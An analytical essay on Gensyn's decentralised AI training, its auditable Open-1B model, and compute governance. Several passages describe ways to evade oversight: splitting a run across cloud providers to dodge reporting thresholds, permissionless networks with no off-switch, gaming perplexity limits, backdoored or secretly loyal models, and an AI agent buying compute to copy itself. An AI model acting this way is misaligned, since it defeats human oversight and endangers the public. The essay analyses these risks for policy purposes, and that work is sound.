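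The other new product was an auditable model, one whose training record lets outsiders rerun and check the steps that produced it. Gensyn released Open-1B in September 2026, and both founders helped write its technical report. The model has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens of public web pages, code and mathematics. Training took about 4 × 10²¹ operations by the usual rule of thumb, less than a hundredth of what Covenant-72B used. Gensyn trained it on 48 H100s rented from Google Cloud, one of the big providers whose dominance the founders had set out to challenge.

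Gensyn decentralised the checking instead. It published the training data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone with an Nvidia GPU, a recent Mac or an ordinary CPU can download an audit program that repeats the work of all 48 GPUs in turn, combines the results in the original order and compares the hash with the published one. Judging from the speed of the original run, one step would take at least 15 minutes on a single H100, and longer on most home machines. To check a step between checkpoints, an auditor would apparently have to replay every step since the last checkpoint first.

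Nobody can feasibly check all 80,957 steps on one home machine, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many people each check a few. They warn that a handful of examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates. If a dishonest trainer tampered with only one step, a random check of 1,000 steps would have about a 1.2% chance of finding it. Full assurance requires at least one honest auditor for every step, which is close to Verde's assumption about suppliers. Donaghy and colleagues do not say how many steps outsiders have checked.

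Even so, Open-1B improves on an ordinary open-source release because outsiders can confirm that the final model came from the published recipe alone. They can't do this with Marin, which publishes its data and methods, because a faithful rerun on different hardware would give slightly different parameters. This partly answers Fielding's 2022 complaint about base models whose bias nobody could trace. An audit can establish which data the model learned from, though it doesn't remove bias.

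Training Open-1B took 27.8 days of computing, compared with about four in ordinary PyTorch at the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured. Their headline figure of a fivefold slowdown excludes the time spent computing hashes. To limit the delay, Gensyn did most of the arithmetic with low-precision 8-bit numbers, and the finished model predicted text less well than an ordinary version of the same design, giving the correct next token about 18% less probability on average. Open-1B also averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size trained on ten times as much text.

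Other researchers are looking for checks that need less computation. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional reruns, and report very little overhead on models of up to 2 billion parameters. To save time, their method accepts some chance of missing a bad run, which more checks can reduce. *ReplayAudit* (2026) covers fine-tuning by an outside supplier, and has the auditor use sealed training records to decide which parts to rerun. This cut the typical audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the supplier had used the wrong step size, but made it 38% longer when the supplier had skipped updates in places that looked normal. Many buyers will prefer a good chance of catching a cheat to certainty at several times the price.

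Gensyn has announced open-8b, a successor to Open-1B. According to Gensyn's *News* page, the new model is still in training and is intended for practical use, whereas Open-1B was meant to prove that an auditable model was possible.

### A continuation or a replacement?

Gensyn's founders originally expected an open compute market to let outsiders train and own models, which would in turn spread control of AI more widely. Gensyn has stopped running the swarms, and it trained its own base model in a large company's data centre. Fielding had already conceded on The Delphi Podcast (which is unrelated to Gensyn's Delphi product) that this was more efficient. Gensyn developed verification so that buyers could trust unknown suppliers, and now also uses it so that the public can check Gensyn.

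Fielding came closest to explaining how the pieces fit together in remarks to The Block. He said that in the long term information markets would be "the driver for autonomous machine learning", with models training on decentralised compute and data and improving by trading on what they know. On this account, Delphi creates the demand a compute market needs, because someone whose model earns money by forecasting has a reason to buy more training. Donaghy and colleagues give a separate reason for the auditable models, arguing that spreading the benefits of AI requires openness about training as well as access to the models.

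The aim is much the same, but the way of reaching it is mostly new. The 2022 argument was about researchers who had ideas and couldn't afford to test them. The approach in Fielding's newer argument favours people whose models make money, who may already be able to afford compute. The argument also gives them no particular reason to buy compute from an open network rather than rent it from Google, as Gensyn did.

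## The case against calls for central oversight of AI, 2023–2026

Some buyers have reason to prefer an open network to Google because Google would turn them away. These might include a researcher whose work annoys a government, or someone training a model to break into power grids. A permissionless network has to serve both, and Fielding and Grieve have said a lot about people like the researcher but very little about people like the attacker.

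### What the founders have said

In November 2023 both founders appeared on *Computational Liberty And The Future of AI*, a podcast episode from the investment firm Eden Block. Its show notes list the takeaway "Regulation is increasing the dangerous bias and inequalities of AI" but give no reasons for it, so the reasoning here is a reconstruction. If testing and legal work cost $10 million for any model, they would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but triple the cost of a $5 million one. Small developers would drop out, fewer models would remain, and the surviving companies would export their views to everyone else, which is the danger Fielding later described on The Delphi Podcast. The argument is reasonable, though a rule that exempts small runs would avoid most of the problem.

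The notes also mention a "right to build", which Fielding repeated to Wilser in 2025: "People should have the right to build machine learning technologies." The founders' most direct recent statement is in the Open-1B report, which they co-wrote. In it, Donaghy and colleagues criticise Anthropic and OpenAI for restricting access to their best models and sometimes giving paying customers a weaker one. They argue that such limits, set by a few companies, hurt open research, and that the companies cite safety while quietly shifting responsibility to users. This complaint is about companies making the rules, so a public regulator could address it as well as an open network could.

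The founders have been much less specific about the dangers of AI itself. In Sunny's transcript of the 2022 Epicenter interview, the host asked Grieve whether superintelligence was what Elon Musk feared. Grieve replied that people often mention it, then turned to brain–computer interfaces, which he thought would lead to superintelligence and raise "a host of ethical issues". Fielding expected society to grow more tolerant of computer systems that sometimes fail, as it tolerates accidents by human drivers. When asked what limits there were on the jobs buyers could submit, he said only that a job had to use gradients, which is a technical limit. The host's question was technical too, so his answer was hardly a statement of policy, but under a permissionless design there is nobody to refuse a job for being dangerous.

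The problem gets harder when the buyer is an AI. In April 2026 the founders discussed autonomous agents with blockchain identities on *Why AI is so centralized*, a podcast hosted by their investor a16z crypto. Such an identity can prove that the same account did two things, but it doesn't reveal who controls the account. An agent with money could therefore buy compute to run copies of itself or train a successor. The closest thing to an answer is a line in the Eden Block notes, "Organic alignment of values drives autonomy", which may mean that agents will gain autonomy as they come to share people's values. But people's values differ, and an agent that shares a thief's values will help the thief. Neither founder appears to have answered this objection in public.

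### Why regulators look at chips

Compute governance means overseeing AI by tracking or restricting the chips and data centres that developers need. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give the reasons for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Big data centres are easy to detect. Suppliers can refuse to sell or rent out chips, whereas anyone can copy data and code. Regulators can count chips and operations, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

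The scale of large training runs explains the appeal of central oversight. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At 40% utilisation, a training run of that size would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, and the chips alone would draw about 20 megawatts.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, examine what happens when those chips are no longer all in one building. They distinguish a company that coordinates several of its own sites from a community that pools machines with no central coordinator. Methods like DiLoCo help both, and the two arrangements create rather different problems for a regulator.

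The first is concealment. A developer who wants to avoid a reporting rule could split a run among four cloud providers, each of which would see only a quarter of it. The sites would need to exchange updates only occasionally; INTELLECT-1 synchronised every 38 minutes. At that interval, with updates compressed as tightly as Covenant AI's, a 100-billion-parameter model would generate only about 5 to 10 megabits a second of outgoing traffic per site, roughly as much as a streamed film. Kryś and colleagues think investigators might still spot the pattern from traffic volumes and internet addresses if the cloud companies share information, and investigators would then have only one customer to stop.

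A permissionless network has the opposite problem, since it is easy to notice but hard to stop. Matching those 29,000 H100s would take about 280,000 top gaming cards at the efficiency of Pluralis's run. Folding@home had about that many GPUs at its peak, though they were older and slower. Nobody can recruit 280,000 strangers in secret, so the authorities would know about the run. But if the machines coordinate directly with one another and replace any that drop out, no single operator can shut the run down when ordered to. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the "no off-switch problem", and warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, frontier runs could also become harder to detect within a decade.

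After training, a stolen or openly published model still needs a lot of hardware to serve many users, so a government can ask a data centre to cut it off. *Beyond Training* (2026) names "Gensyn-class platforms" among the networks that could split a single request across machines in several countries, which would make the model much harder to cut off.

None of this has happened at the frontier. The largest decentralised run so far used about 200 times less computation than the 10²⁶ threshold, and Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training protocol was yet fully decentralised. They also expected the biggest companies to stay ahead, since they can adopt any method that works. But Epoch AI points out that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on training over the internet staying far behind.

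Gensyn's supporters therefore face a dilemma. a16z crypto's *Investing in Gensyn* predicted that the network could increase the compute available for machine learning by a factor of 10 to 100. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) likewise presents decentralised training as a direct attack on the bottleneck that makes compute governance possible. If they are right, the safety worry is serious. If the network stays small, the worry is minor, but the network also does little to reduce the big companies' control of frontier AI.

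### What the 2026 proposals would require

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none had become law.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. But in a DiLoCo-style run, every worker holds the whole model during training, so strangers in several countries would already have copies by the time anyone applied for approval. The regulator would have to approve the run before it began, unless the network split the model so that no participant could obtain all of it, as Pluralis has proposed.

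The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The first two provisions require a place to send evaluators and someone for an injured person to sue. On a permissionless network, the defendant could be the person who ordered the training, the owners of the machines, the token holders or the company that wrote the software. The person who ordered the training seems the natural choice, but they might be identifiable only by their account on the network.

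Gensyn today would be much easier to regulate than the network it planned in 2022. It is a company with an address, it trained Open-1B itself, and at Delphi's launch it chose who could create markets. Open-1B is almost certainly too small to be affected by these proposals.

The third idea came from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

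perplexity = e^L

where L is the average loss per token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A lower number means better prediction.

A protocol could apply such a limit without a central office. Suppliers could measure the loss on an agreed text, others could rerun the measurement, and the program could stop paying for training once perplexity fell below the limit. But anyone who has the checkpoint file can continue training elsewhere. A developer could also make a model predict the test text badly without making it less capable. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic made a broader version of this objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), arguing that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable.

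### The danger of putting someone in charge

Central control has its own risks, and some safety researchers take them as seriously as Gensyn does. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for the research group Forethought, that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. AI systems could replace them and obey only the leader. A developer could also make a model secretly loyal to one person while it appears to serve everyone, or a few insiders could keep the most powerful systems to themselves.

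This supports the founders' fear of concentration better than anything they have said themselves, but it doesn't support a network that nobody can oversee. Davidson and colleagues want several independent bodies to have access to powerful AI, along with audits for secret loyalties and closer government oversight of the leading labs. Kryś and colleagues also list protection against concentrated power as a benefit of decentralisation, but take no position on whether decentralisation is good or bad overall.

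Another common objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own interests. In a16z's interview *David Sacks* (2025), Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto adviser, accuses certain AI companies of pursuing it. Neither a16z nor Sacks is neutral, since the firm's crypto arm backs Gensyn and Sacks was in government. Still, the risk is real, because the labs have most of the expertise a regulator would need. That is a good reason to publish the criteria, let developers appeal and have more than one body watching, but a weaker reason to have no regulator, because the labs would then go on setting their own limits, which is what Donaghy and colleagues complain about.

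In late 2024, Dean Ball raised a more practical difficulty with compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold will apply to smaller and smaller developers. If the government raises it, more efficient models will fall below it. Within 18 months of the original GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters had matched it on key benchmarks. Ball suspects that governments can't control AI and will drive its development underground if they try.

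He is probably right that no fixed threshold can permanently stop an ability from spreading. But oversight of the largest training runs can still be useful if it reveals a dangerous ability a few years before small developers can reproduce it. Software companies could use that time to fix the weaknesses an AI hacker would exploit. Kryś and colleagues similarly think decentralised AI may need no intervention if it stays well behind the frontier and defences improve in time.

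### What an audit can prove

Gensyn offers auditable training as an alternative to central oversight. When it introduced Open-1B, it called such training "the best defense against the future of AI we're being warned about". How good a defence it is depends on which danger is meant.

It works best against secret loyalties. A complete audit would rule out undisclosed examples that teach the model to obey a hidden master.

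But a developer could put the harmful examples in the published data. They would pass the audit, and somebody would still have to notice them. Open-1B's 400 billion tokens come to roughly 300 billion words, which would take one person about 2,300 years to read without a break. Software can search the text far faster, but only for things somebody has thought to look for.

A model can also learn something dangerous that nobody meant to teach it. Donaghy and colleagues write that an audit lets people be certain which biases may be present. That seems too strong, because people can know what data a model was trained on without knowing what it learned. Fielding explained on Epicenter in 2022 that even if you tracked every update to a network, the record would be so enormous that it would still be hard to say why a parameter had its value. Open-1B makes those updates repeatable but no easier to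 interpret.

An audit also doesn't restrict who uses the model. A criminal could download a perfectly audited model and train it further on malicious code. Gensyn's kind of audit makes misuse harder to prevent, because the public can check the training only if Gensyn publishes the data, the code and the checkpoints. Publishing all of this is harmless for a weak model like Open-1B, but it would be extremely dangerous for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

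### The same tools in a regulator's hands

A regulator could get much of the benefit without the publication, in roughly this way:

1. Before training, the lab gives the regulator hashes of its data and code. During training, it adds a hash of the model's state at every step. The hashes commit the lab to one version of events without revealing the contents.
2. The regulator picks steps at random, and the lab reruns them in its own building while inspectors watch. The results must match the hashes.
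3. The inspectors work out the total computation from the model's size, the number of steps and the tokens processed at each step, and compare it with the legal threshold.
4. They examine the data on site and test the finished model for dangerous abilities.

Having inspectors use the lab's own chips might also cost less than Gensyn's method. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, where a computation gives the same digits each time on the same machine, from reproducibility across different hardware. Gensyn needs reproducibility because its auditors use whatever machines they own, and this requirement makes training much more expensive. With a slowdown like Open-1B's, a $100 million run would cost about $500 million. Inspectors who use the lab's own chips could rely on determinism alone, although the lab would still have to fix the order in which its machines process data and combine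 results.

Nobody has shown that auditing with sealed records and selective reruns works at the frontier. The main experiment in *ReplayAudit*, which also relies on this method, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 15,000 instructions. An audit of a declared run also can't rule out that the lab secretly trained a second model on other chips. To rule that out, the regulator has to know how many chips the lab has and how they were used. Auditing therefore makes compute governance more informative but can't replace it.

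### Production, ownership and oversight

Calls to "decentralise AI" tend to treat who runs the machines, who controls the finished models and who can inspect or stop the work as one question. A project can be centralised in some of these respects and not in others. Gensyn trained Open-1B in one company's data centre, gave the model away and left the checking to the public. Pluralis used strangers' machines but decided who could join. A government could centralise oversight while spreading control of the models if it inspected large training runs and required labs to give universities and smaller companies access to the results.

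The founders' argument about expensive compute and idle hardware concerns who runs the machines. Fielding's argument about bias, which concerns who controls the models, is a good reason to want many developers, but all of them could still be subject to the same safety rules.

Only the argument about censorship counts directly against central oversight. An authority that can stop dangerous training can also stop training it merely dislikes. This is a strong objection to licensing small models, which can do limited harm and which a government might well want to suppress. It is much weaker near the frontier, where a training run that no one could stop could hurt people who had no say in it. A rule requiring approval only above 10²⁶ operations would not have applied to any decentralised run so far.

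A permissionless network would have trouble enforcing even that rule, because participants could copy the software and delete the check. *Beyond Training* concludes that regulators would then have to fall back on regulating the chips. Grieve had rejected Intel's secure chips as a choke point. If a network like the one he described ever reached the frontier, governments would have a much stronger reason to build a similar choke point into every advanced chip.
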